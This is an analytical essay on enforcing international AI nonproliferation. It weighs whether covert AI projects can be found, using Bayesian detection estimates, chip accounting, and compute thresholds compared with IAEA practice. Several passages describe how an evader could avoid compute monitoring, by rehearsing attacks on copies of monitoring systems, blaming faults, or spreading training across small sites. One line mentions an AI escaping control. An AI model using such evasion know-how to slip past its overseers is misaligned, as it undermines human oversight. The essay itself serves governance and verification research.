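# Proving that no covert AI project exists and hiding one: what the asymmetry means for enforcing AI nonproliferation

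## The claim that denial needs a smaller lead, and the objection from hidden projects

AI nonproliferation is the effort to keep states, companies and other groups from building AI systems beyond some limit, much as nuclear nonproliferation aims to keep the number of nuclear-armed states small. Some advocates would cap the computation that goes into a single system and others would cap what the system can do, but most have artificial superintelligence (ASI) in mind, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The enforcer is the state or coalition that tries to hold others to the limit. The evader is a state or group that tries to exceed it through a covert project, which is an AI development effort whose owner conceals its chips, site and staff.

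No international limit of this kind is in force, but detailed proposals exist. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, published Plan A. It recommends a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China and a delay of superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, have drafted treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a halt that could last decades.

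One view is that a state needs a smaller lead in AI to stop others from building dangerous systems than to dominate them by force. The objection is that the state would have to find every project that matters, since an evader succeeds if even one stays hidden.

### What a frontier AI project needs

Developers build the most capable ("frontier") models through training runs, long computations that set the hundreds of billions or trillions of numerical weights on which a model's behavior depends. These computations run on specialized chips, which analysts often count in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one H100, a data-center chip from the American company Nvidia, so a newer chip with twice the power counts as two. Frontier development takes thousands of H100s. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 of them, or about $31,000 each. At that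 price, 10,000 chips would cost a little over $300 million, excluding buildings and electricity.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog essay by a contributor to the plan, describes the giant data centers that hold most of the world's AI chips as the size of small cities, using as much electricity as entire power plants produce. Only a few companies, including Nvidia and China's Huawei, can design the chips, and only a few factories can make them, including those of TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China.

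People and ideas are harder to count. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, lists talent, computing power and chip factories among the inputs states compete over (NIPP 2026). Skilled staff improve algorithms, and better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some kinds of research as well as the scale of training.

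### What it means to lead

Commentators usually measure a lead in AI by how long the runner-up would need to match what the leader has now. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped and left everyone else alone, the next closest developer would likely need a couple of years. A US Commerce Department analysis, reported in Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro only about eight months behind. By the six- and eight-month estimates, the US lead over China is shorter than the 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities that Anthropic, the American AI company, has called enormously advantageous.

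Measuring a lead in months is convenient but can mislead. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that there is no finishing line at which a state that arrives a week early takes everything. The gap in capability is what counts, and China would be unlikely to lose its standing if its systems always stayed nearly as good as American ones. Six months may be a small gap while progress is slow and a very large one once AI systems speed up AI research. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that a small initial lead might compound into a much larger one.

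A state or a company can also use its lead to delay AI development while it works on safety. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans for making AI safe partly by how much delay is possible. That is one to three years if the US government secures the time, and two to nine months if a leading company has only its own head start. In this context, a "margin" is the lead, in time or in capability, that a particular aim requires.

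### The lower-bar claim

The lower-bar claim is that enforcing AI nonproliferation requires a smaller lead than military dominance does. No prominent author seems to have argued for this outright, though it is implicit in strategies that would use a lead in AI to enforce limits on everyone else.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, describes one such strategy, called "US National Project", in which the US government races to develop advanced AI and then establishes unilateral control over AI development worldwide. The team drew the scenario from writings by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and considers the project unacceptably dangerous. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring a decisive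 military advantage and adds that every month of lead will also matter for safety. The closest match to the lower-bar claim is a question that *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* leaves open, which is whether a project might aim at one specific strategic capability instead of building superintelligence first and looking for an advantage afterwards. A specific aim could keep the AI less capable, and so less likely to escape control. Holding others below a limit would be one such aim.

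The first argument for the claim is that denial has a narrow target. An enforcer that wants to stop dangerous AI can focus on large training runs and some research, and leave a rival's army, economy and government alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the ordinary economy, and that verification regimes have historically succeeded under those conditions. NIPP takes nearly the opposite view. It regards AI as a general-purpose capability, so it considers counting and capping AI like weapons a category error.

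Much of that disagreement depends on where the limit is set. A ban singles out one activity if it covers only the very largest training runs, but not if it extends to ordinary commercial models. Even the largest runs cannot be identified from the hardware alone, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one. Scher and colleagues therefore make telling the two apart the starting point of chip monitoring.

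The small number of suppliers and the large size of the sites also help the enforcer, which can watch a handful of factories and look for buildings that are hard to miss. This advantage may not last. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that the concentration of the chip industry is temporary, that Chinese firms can eventually replicate what the leading suppliers do, and that reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China show how leaky controls already are. Scher and colleagues partly agree, warning that looser supply chains become more likely the longer an agreement is delayed.

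An enforcer also does not have to defeat its rival's military, as a state seeking a decisive strategic advantage would. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes such an advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Against a nuclear-armed rival, this means reducing the expected harm from retaliation to a level the attacker could bear. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* says the attacker would have to destroy almost all of the rival's missile silos, mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines. A capability that works 95% of the time would not change the stakes, according to an interview summary from Rodriguez. A modest lead in AI is probably not enough to achieve this. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might overwhelm a rival that has only today's systems and still give no decisive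 advantage over one whose AI is slightly behind.

Stopping a rival's project looks easier by comparison. Katzke and Futerman point out that if states can see early on that a project will lead to dominance, they could halt it through military intervention or coercion. Their argument doesn't require the intervening state to be ahead in AI, and a state that is behind has, if anything, a stronger motive to intervene. So denial could require almost no lead when everyone knows where the project is. However, Katzke and Futerman also think that a strike on a nuclear power's data centers could start a war, even if the attacker meant to keep the strike limited.

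### The objection, premise by premise

All of this concerns projects that the enforcer knows about. The objection from hidden projects starts from the fact that an enforcer cannot sanction, inspect or sabotage a data center it has never found. Each premise below is followed by what a critic would have to show to reject it.

1. Denial succeeds only if the enforcer stops every significant project, where "significant" means large enough to reach a dangerous capability before the enforcer can respond. A critic would have to show that denial still serves its purpose while some such project runs on.
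2. One missed project is enough for failure. Rejecting this takes evidence that the damage from a single miss is reversible, for instance because the enforcer's own systems could contain whatever the evader had built.
3. An evader can hide a project at acceptable cost. Here the critic needs to show that concealment costs more, in money, delay and the risk of punishment, than the project is worth to its owner.
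4. A hidden project can reach a dangerous capability. This fails if the number of chips that an evader can hide is too small, or the progress they allow too slow.
5. Military dominance carries no equal burden of search. It would be enough to show that a state bent on dominance must also find things that its rival hides, and missile submarines are an obvious candidate.
6. Therefore denial needs the larger margin. Someone who accepted the five premises could still resist this conclusion by showing that the enforcer can meet a heavier burden of search with something other than a longer lead.

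This argument depends heavily on the definition of "significant". If a significant project is one the enforcer could not respond to in time, then missing it is a failure almost by definition, and the second premise adds little to the first. The dispute is over which projects count as significant. A laboratory with a few dozen chips does not count under present methods, so no enforcer has to find it.

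Premises 3 and 4 are in tension because a small project is easier to hide but slower to become dangerous. According to a passage from Plan A quoted on a comments page of the AI Futures Project, a covert project must both stay undetected and progress fast enough to succeed. Plan A concludes that the strategy would not be worthwhile for an evader. One reader replied that this leaves out part of the payoff. If China signed the agreement and also ran a covert project, it would gain from slower American progress even if the covert project failed. The reply is partly right, since "acceptable cost" depends on everything the evader gains. But China would gain from slower American progress under the agreement even without cheating, so what the covert project adds still has to justify the risk of discovery.

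Katzke and Futerman more flatly reject the possibility of concealment, calling secrecy "likely impossible given the scale required." But they are considering a state racing to be first to superintelligence, with a project at or beyond the frontier. An evader under a nonproliferation regime could succeed with a smaller project, particularly if everyone else has stopped. Astral Codex Ten's essay assumes that a small share of existing chips escapes tracing, and cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that an evader using them would need more than a decade to build an AI that gave it a decisive advantage. The essay concedes that the scheme stops working once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous system, because anyone might then be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Premise 4 could therefore be false when an agreement starts and true twenty years later.

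The premises show at most that denial involves a harder search than dominance. The conclusion does not clearly follow, because a harder search does not necessarily require a longer lead. A longer lead in AI helps the search indirectly, since better AI may improve the analysis of intelligence and the enforcer has more time to find a covert project before it catches up. Inspectors, informants and access to factory records also help, and a state can have all of these without a longer lead. If a longer lead did not help the search at all, the proper conclusion would be that denial is hard whatever the lead, which is different from the claim in step 6.

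### Agreed and imposed enforcement

The burden of the search depends on whether the other side has consented to it. In an agreed regime, states accept the limit, declare what they have and let inspectors in. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, in which each would verify the other, making both countries enforcers and potential evaders. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to chips, and the parties could also use mandatory reporting, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to sites a state has not declared.

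Imposed enforcement, such as the US National Project, has no such access. Another form of it is the scenario that *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls "Threat of Sabotage," in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to interfere with each other's projects. The MIRI team thinks this is stable only while states can see much of what their rivals are doing. The team thinks visibility is probably high today, because frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. Analysts disagree about whether such threats are coercive or defensive, but either way the enforcer has to find projects from the outside. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* quotes Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation and colleagues, who consider the threats "unilateral and coercive," and replies that a state which threatens sabotage to keep a balance of power is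 defending itself.

Consent also changes the lead's purpose, from enforcing the limit to bargaining for it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that a safety protocol with China was possible only because the United States was ahead, Axios reported. Astral Codex Ten's essay similarly suggests that China might accept Plan A partly because it is losing the race and would do better with an enforced tie. NIPP, citing similar facts, warns that China gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their agreement. A state that imposes the limit on unwilling rivals, by contrast, would have to keep its lead for as long as enforcement lasted, if its power to enforce rests on that lead. The lower-bar claim therefore involves two different quantities, the lead needed to persuade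 rivals to sign an agreement and the lead needed to impose the limit without their consent.

Real arrangements could combine consent and pressure. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join willingly, but they also expect that a determined coalition led by the United States and China could suppress AI development elsewhere enough that it would pose no threat. Under such a regime, the two powers would agree with each other and put pressure on any state that refused.

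### Searching for sites and accounting for chips

An enforcer can look for a covert project in two ways. It can search for the site using satellite images, power consumption and human sources, or it can account for the chips, starting from factory output and tracing each batch to its present location. Plan A relies heavily on accounting for chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's essay, the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centers where each side could send auditors.

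Visiting a thousand sites shows the enforcer what is at those sites, but gives it no total to check them against. Chip accounting provides that total. Suppose that production and sales records show deliveries of 1,000,000 H100e to a country, that inspectors locate 960,000 of them, and that the country documents the scrapping of 10,000 more. The remaining 30,000 are unexplained. Some of the gap will be clerical error, and some of the chips will be in small offices, but a covert project that draws on those deliveries cannot be larger than 30,000 H100e, wherever it is. Verification specialists use the term "completeness" for whether a declaration leaves anything out. With a chip account, the enforcer can assess completeness from the number of unexplained chips instead of having to check every building in the country.

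That number is only as accurate as the records behind it. Chips from an undisclosed factory are missing from the account, and smuggled chips are recorded under the wrong country. An account for China alone could therefore balance even if thousands of chips registered to buyers elsewhere were running there. A worldwide account would catch the smuggling, but it requires records from every large producer. Without China's agreement, an American enforcer could probably get Nvidia's and TSMC's records but would have to estimate the output of Huawei and SMIC.

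## The probability of missing a project and the probability of staying hidden

The claim that no covert AI project exists is universal, so a single hidden data center would make it false. Finding one project would disprove the claim, but proving it requires searching every place where a project could be, and an enforcer can never be certain that its list of places is complete. Premises 1 and 2 of the objection, that the enforcer must stop every significant project and that one miss is enough for failure, rest on this difference.

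Governments rarely have proof of what their rivals are not doing, so they act on probabilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, concludes that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e with full confidence, although a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. An enforcer therefore can't expect to be certain that no covert project exists, but it can work out how much an unsuccessful search should lower its estimate of the probability that one does.

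### What an unsuccessful search is worth

The more likely a search is to find a project if one exists, the stronger the evidence of absence when it finds nothing. An inspector who walks through a warehouse and sees no chips has good evidence that it doesn't hold 10,000 of them, but little evidence that there isn't one in a desk drawer.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let p be the prior, the enforcer's probability before searching that a significant covert project exists. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the search finds such a project if there is one. If the search never produces a false alarm, the residual risk after it finds nothing is

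residual risk = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The numerator is the probability that a project exists and the search misses it. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that there is no project, in which case the search also finds nothing.

In 1,000 imagined cases with a prior of 20% and a detection probability of 80%, a project exists in 200, and the search finds 160 of them and misses 40. The search also finds nothing in the 800 cases without a project, so it comes up empty 840 times. A project exists in 40 of those, which is a residual risk of about 4.8%. With a prior of 50%, the same search misses 100 projects and comes up empty 600 times, for a residual risk of about 17%. An enforcer that starts with the higher prior therefore faces more than three times the residual risk after the same search and the same result.

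When a weak search finds nothing, that is little evidence that no project exists. If the search had only a 20% chance of detecting a project, finding nothing lowers a 20% prior probability that one exists to just under 17%. Lowering it to 1% would take a detection probability of 96%, or 99% if the prior were 50%.

Both inputs are hard to estimate. The prior is mostly a judgment about the other state's motives and means, so two analysts who disagree about those will still disagree after a search that finds nothing, though both should be less worried. The prior also depends partly on d, because a state that expects discovery is less likely to start a project. *How to Catch a GPU* says that it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies can achieve by combining all their methods. It estimates how large a site must be before an enforcer would notice it, but it assumes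 that nobody is deliberately hiding the site and warns that active concealment makes detection harder. In the formula, d should be the probability of detecting a site that somebody is hiding, which is lower than the probability for an ordinary data center of the same size.

Chip smuggling allows a rare comparison between what has come to light and what probably happened. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gathers indictments and investigative reporting on Nvidia chips that reached China in violation of US export controls. This evidence points to nearly 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025, against a median estimate of 660,000 for the true total. Public evidence would therefore cover a little under half of the smuggled chips, but the 90% range for the total runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the share could be anything from less than a fifth to nearly all. The share of chips doesn't directly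 measure the probability of detecting a project, and intelligence agencies presumably know more than prosecutors and journalists have published. Still, an estimate of 95% for d would need a specific justification.

### Finding every project

Suppose that N significant projects exist at once and that the enforcer finds each with probability d. If finding or missing one project does not change the chance of finding another, the probability of finding all of them is d to the power N. With a 95% chance of finding each project, the enforcer has a 77% chance of finding all of them if there are five, and 36% if there are twenty.

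Even an enforcer with a 95% chance of detecting each project will, on average, miss one out of twenty. To have a 95% chance of finding all twenty, it would need about a 99.7% chance of detecting each one.

The force of this numerical objection depends almost entirely on N, the number of significant projects that really exist, which is much smaller than the number of states that might like to have one. Astral Codex Ten's essay says that no country other than the United States and China can do much with AI, so bringing the others into Plan A is not strictly necessary. If that is right, N would be one or two in the early years of an agreement, and the need to find every project would reduce the enforcer's chance of success only slightly. If there is one project and the enforcer has a 95% chance of finding it, the chance of failure is 5%.

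Independence between projects is also doubtful. Two projects may buy from the same smuggler, so that discovering one leads investigators to the other. They may also use the same kind of concealment, so that the enforcer tends to find both or neither. If each project's own detection probability stays at 95%, such links make it more likely that the enforcer finds all of them. In the extreme case where it finds either all twenty or none, the chance of complete success is 95% instead of 36%, but failure leaves twenty projects at large instead of one. Under Premise 2, these failures are equally bad because a single miss counts as complete failure. Anyone who thinks that twenty hidden projects are more dangerous than one must therefore reject part of the premise.

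The calculation also assumes that the enforcer has only one chance to find each project. Real searches continue, so an enforcer can later find a project it missed at first. A miss becomes final only when the project has reached a dangerous capability, or has come so close that the enforcer can no longer respond. Premise 2 therefore holds only for projects that stay hidden until that point.

### Staying hidden on every channel

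The evader has to escape every method of detection for as long as the project runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several ways to look for undeclared clusters of AI chips, including inspections, information from companies that supply data centers, satellite or aerial images, and open sources such as social media posts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also includes power grid analysis and human sources, such as spies, whistleblowers and people who leak by accident. It says human sources "can add confidence" that no secret development is taking place, which is the kind of gradual support that Bayes' rule describes. Each method is a channel through which evidence of a project could reach the enforcer, and the number of possible channels is fairly large. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 promising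 mechanisms for checking restrictions on research and groups those aimed at covert projects separately.

Suppose that five independent channels each have a 10% chance per year of revealing the project. To stay hidden for three years, the project must escape detection fifteen times, each with probability 0.9, so its chance of staying hidden is 0.9 to the power 15, or about 21%. With only one channel, its chance over the same three years would be 73%. With all five, its chance is 59% after one year and about 0.5% after ten.

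The 10% figure is illustrative. If each channel had a 3% chance per year of detecting the project, the project would have a 63% chance of staying hidden for three years. At 20%, it would have less than a 4% chance. The number of working channels matters as much as their strength, and it depends on whether the other state consents. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) finds that national technical means (a state's own satellites and other remote monitoring) have limited ability to identify concerted attempts at concealment. On-site inspections give more robust reassurance, but only if the inspected state agrees to them. If refusal left the enforcer with two working channels instead of five, each with a 10% chance per year, the project's chance of staying hidden for three years would rise from 21% to 53%.

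The risk that someone will reveal a covert project rises with the importance of the work and the number of people who know about it. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay about AI companies that might secretly automate their own research, lists leaks among the common objections to the idea that they could keep it quiet. In a simple model where each person who knows has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of giving the project away, the probability that everyone keeps the secret for three years is about 55% with 200 people and only about 5% with 1,000. An evader that hires more staff to work faster therefore also gives the enforcer more potential informants. But the model assumes that each person decides independently. Employees of a closed military program live under the same surveillance and face the same punishments, so whatever keeps one of them silent probably keeps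 most of them silent.

### Channels that fail together

The same doubt applies to all the channels. Multiplying 0.9 by itself fifteen times is correct only if escaping one channel does not make it easier to escape the next. Suppose there is a 20% chance that none of the five channels can detect the project, and an 80% chance that they all work as described. The project's chance of staying hidden for three years is then 20% plus 80% of 21%, or about 36%.

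Waiting longer does not solve this. With independent channels, the chance of survival falls toward zero over time, but with the shared blind spot it never falls below 20%, so the residual risk has a floor too. For an enforcer who starts with a prior of 20%, ten years without a discovery would reduce the residual risk to about 0.1% with independent channels, but only to 4.9% with the shared blind spot. That is almost the same as after the single search with an 80% detection probability.

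A shared blind spot can arise in several ways. The enforcer may wrongly assume that a project needs a large site, and so use every channel to search for large sites when better algorithms have made smaller ones sufficient. Chips from an undisclosed factory would escape every method that starts from sales records. An evader with spies inside the enforcer's intelligence service might learn about all the searches in advance.

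Errors of this kind are hard for the people making them to notice. The same problem arises in verifying climate agreements, which JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, has studied. Instruments can measure the carbon dioxide in the air, but estimating how much a country emitted requires a model of how the gas moved from its source to the instrument. The Federation of American Scientists' summary of the study, *JASON*, reports that uncertainty in the model will often exceed uncertainty in the measurements, and that modeling errors often give no sign that they are there. Better instruments would not help much with such errors, just as sharper satellite images would not help an enforcer that has the wrong idea of what to look for.

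Some channels also depend on each other by design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends satellite images and open sources especially in combination with inspections of suspect sites. A faint clue that would prove nothing alone can then send inspectors to the right building. But if inspectors go only where satellites have found something suspicious, they will also miss any site that the satellites miss. Inspections then add much less than a separate 10% chance of detection per year, unless inspectors make some visits without prior suspicion.

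An enforcer therefore gains more from a channel that works when the others fail than from one that fails with them. In the example with the 20% blind spot, adding a sixth channel of the same strength lowers the project's three-year survival from 36% to 32% if the new channel shares the blind spot. If the new channel keeps working when the others are blind, survival falls to 27%, so the enforcer gains about twice as much for the same effort. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* follows the same reasoning by listing each method's gaps alongside the other methods that could fill them.

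Independence can fail even when every channel has some chance of detecting every project. Some projects are better hidden than others, and a site that satellites miss one year will probably be missed the next. Suppose that half of all projects are poorly hidden, with an 18% chance of detection per channel per year, and half are well hidden, with a 2% chance. The average is still 10%, but the average project's chance of staying hidden for three years rises from 21% to 39%, because the enforcer quickly finds the poorly hidden projects and keeps missing the others.

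A long period without a discovery should therefore also make the enforcer doubt its own methods. In the example with the shared blind spot, the chance that the channels were blind was 20% at the outset, but it is about 55% among projects that last three years undetected. If a project exists by then, the enforcer has more likely been searching in the wrong way than been unlucky. More years of the same search will provide little reassurance, so the enforcer would do better to try a new method.

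### The covert adversary

The evader's burden has a formal counterpart in cryptography. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2010) studies how parties who distrust one another can compute something together, such as the result of an electronic auction or election, without revealing their private data. Earlier work had mostly assumed that an opponent was either "semi-honest", following the rules but trying to learn what it can from the messages it sees, or "malicious", willing to do anything. Protection against malicious parties was possible but usually too inefficient to use. Aumann and Lindell proposed the "covert adversary", who is willing to cheat but does not want the others to find out. They thought this described many business, political and diplomatic settings, where exposure damages a party's reputation.

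Their definition includes a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. If a strategy lets a party cheat successfully with probability p, the honest parties must detect cheating with a probability of at least ε times p. At ε = 1, they always catch a cheater. Protocols with a lower ε can be much more efficient, as one of theirs shows. One party prepares several encrypted copies of a computation, and the other opens all but one to check them, then uses the remaining one. Someone who has tampered with one copy succeeds only if that copy is left unopened. A second safeguard splits the private data into random shares. With three copies and three shares, the deterrence factor is one half, and with ten of each it is about nine tenths.

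Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* applies this model to data centers under an AI agreement between rival states. The proposed system would record traffic in and out of AI chips and check random samples of it later. Cankaya argues that the system does not need perfect security, even though the state that owns the data center may have some of the best hackers in the world. An openly hostile attacker can try again after every failure, but a state that wants to look compliant loses if the monitors detect it once. The monitoring side can keep adding layers of security until the probability of detection times the loss from exposure exceeds the expected gain from cheating. Another MIRI paper, *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), describes this as a reversal of the "defender's dilemma" in cybersecurity,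 where the defender has to stop every attack and the attacker needs only one success.

According to the objection from hidden projects, the enforcer must succeed against every project. Under the covert adversary model, the evader must avoid detection through every channel in every year. Both can be true, because an enforcer may face many projects and still have many chances to find each one.

Cankaya's argument applies only partly to undeclared sites. The proposed system covers facilities whose locations both sides know, with guards at the entrance and monitors on the cables. It cannot find a building that the owner has not declared. An enforcer looking for such a building can still add channels, but they will usually be weaker than a device attached to the chips.

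The model's main assumption is that exposure defeats the evader, and Cankaya mentions a reason why it might not. A mismatch in the records could come from cheating, a software error, or a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory. An evader who can blame a malfunction has less to fear from detection, while an enforcer that treats every fault as a violation will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree beforehand on how an investigation gets from an anomaly to a finding of error or malice. A building full of undeclared chips is harder to explain away than a failed checksum, so this problem may be less severe once inspectors are inside a covert site. It may be just as severe before then, when the enforcer has only a suspicious power line or a single informant.

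An evader can also practice. Cankaya notes that a state could secretly test attacks on a copy of the monitoring system and use only those that work reliably. The attack would still have to get past every layer at once, on each attempt. But an attack that has worked a hundred times on an accurate copy will probably work the next time too. Fifteen chances of detection therefore reduce the evader's probability of staying hidden much less than multiplying the probabilities would suggest.

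Aumann and Lindell expected parties to weigh the risk of exposure against the benefit of cheating, and they warned that their guarantee does not rule out successful cheating. In one version of their definition, a cheater obtains the other parties' data even if those parties notice the cheating. They compare this version to a law that lets bank robbers keep the money after their arrest. In a stricter version, a cheater who is detected learns nothing. The same distinction matters for AI, because discovery defeats the evader only if it comes early enough and the enforcer acts on it. If the enforcer finds a project halfway through training, it may be able to stop the work before a dangerous model exists. If it arrives after training is complete, the evader may already have copied the weights elsewhere.

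### How the number of projects and the time they need decide the result

One calculation describes both the enforcer's burden and the evader's. If each of N projects independently stays hidden with probability s, the chance that at least one stays hidden is 1 − (1 − s)^N. The table gives this chance for projects that each face five independent channels, each with a 10% yearly chance of detecting the project.

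| Time each project must stay hidden | 1 project | 5 projects | 20 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 59% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 3 years | 21% | 68% | 99% |
| 5 years | 7% | 31% | 77% |
| 10 years | 0.5% | 3% | 10% |

The enforcer is more likely to miss a project when there are more evaders, fewer channels, and less time to search because each evader needs only a short time. The earlier figure of 95% was demanding, since these five channels would take almost six years to reach it against a single project. If there is a 20% chance that none of the channels can detect any of the projects, every figure in the table rises to at least 20%. A longer search reduces the chance of missing a project through bad luck, but it cannot reduce that 20%.

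At the start of an agreement like Plan A, conditions would favor finding a covert project. Few states have enough chips for one, and the AI Futures Project estimates that it would need more than a decade to reach decisive advantage, which puts this case near the bottom left of the table. An evader with a lesser goal could need less time.

As algorithms and chips improve, the number of potential evaders could grow while the time available to find them shrinks. An enforcer that began with one potential evader and ten years to find it could end up with twenty and only one year. If the search did not improve to match, the chance that at least one project survives would rise from 0.5% to near certainty.

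## What counts as a significant project: compute thresholds

An inspector needs a compute threshold to tell whether a building full of chips is a significant project. The threshold is the amount of computation above which a training run falls under the rules, or the number of chips above which a site does. Where it is set also determines how many projects the enforcer has to find.

Suppose a country has two hidden projects of 20,000 H100e and eight of 500. If the threshold is 10,000 H100e, the enforcer has to find only the two large projects, and with a 95% chance of finding each, it will find both about 90% of the time. If the threshold is 100 H100e, it has to find all ten, and with a 60% chance of finding each small one, its chance of finding them all drops to 1.5%. The projects and the danger they pose are the same in both cases. A low enough threshold can therefore make the objection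 from hidden projects look overwhelming, but missing a project of 500 H100e matters only if 500 H100e can do serious harm.

A high threshold leaves the enforcer with few, conspicuous targets. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a US executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, that covered clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s, so a million H100e could fill at most ten such sites. With a threshold of 16 H100e, the same compute could be split among as many as 62,500 sites. Smaller sites are also harder to detect. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* warns that rough estimates of computation from energy use may reveal only large violations. But a high threshold permits everything below it, including any dangerous project that needs fewer chips.

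### The significant quantity of nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have used a threshold of this kind for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. The threshold is 8 kg of plutonium (the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg) or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency based these amounts on what a violator would need, allowing for losses during manufacture.

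The IAEA also considers how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. Separated plutonium could take only days or weeks, so inspectors aim to notice a missing significant quantity within about a month. They allow about a year for low-enriched uranium because it needs further enrichment first.

States may not divert smaller amounts either. The significant quantity only sets how large a loss inspectors' methods must be able to detect. An AI agreement could likewise set a low legal limit and a higher threshold for judging whether the search is good enough. An undetected cluster slightly over the legal limit would then be a violation, but it would not show that denial had failed.

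A comparable figure for AI would be based on how much computation a dangerous capability requires. Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion of these per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If it averages 40% of that speed, it completes about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. So if a dangerous system took 10^26 FLOP to train and the enforcer needed a year to respond, a significant project would be one with at least 8,000 H100s.

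The arithmetic is easy, but it needs a reliable figure for how much training is dangerous. Weapons designers learned from experiments how much plutonium a bomb takes, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. Chips also differ from plutonium because a smaller number can do the same work if they run for longer. In two years, 4,000 H100s can do as much computation as 8,000 do in one, whereas four kilograms of plutonium is still half a significant quantity after ten years.

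The figure would also fall sharply once someone had trained a dangerous model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. An evader with a copy of the finished model would need only those few. Barnett adds that nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted, and therefore favors preventing the training over trying to control the model afterwards.

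The biggest problem with the analogy is that compute thresholds go out of date. The IAEA can keep its 8 kg threshold because the physics of fission doesn't change, but AI developers find ways every year to reach the same capability with less computation. Any compute threshold that is right when states sign an agreement will soon be too high.

### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues handle the uncertainty by setting low thresholds that the parties can change later. Their agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Existing laws are much looser and mostly regulate large runs instead of banning them. According to Rahman, the EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's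 SB 53 requires transparency and incident reporting above 10^26 FLOP.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites Epoch AI's estimates that training took 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. Monitoring would thus begin at about five times GPT-2's training compute, and the ban at about a twentieth of GPT-4's. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been illegal.

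The draft would also require any cluster above 16 H100e to be registered and kept in a monitored facility. This supports the limit on training, because 16 H100s running at 40% of full speed would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, so the rule on reporting medium-sized runs would depend on voluntary compliance at any site small enough to escape registration.

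Barnett names two conditions for training thresholds to work. Advanced models must need large, monitored clusters to train, and the models developers can train below the threshold must remain harmless. Spreading a training run over many small sites threatens the first condition, and better algorithms threaten both.

### Training spread over many small sites

Developers normally put all the chips for a training run in one place because the chips must constantly exchange results over very fast connections. In distributed training, groups of chips at separate sites work on their own for longer and exchange less. MIRI's draft had always prohibited distributed training above the limit, since its definition of a cluster includes chips that are "networked to perform workloads together." But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that a prohibition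 is not necessarily enforceable. Each site would look like a small cluster that needs no registration, and an owner whose site was discovered could deny that it was part of anything larger.

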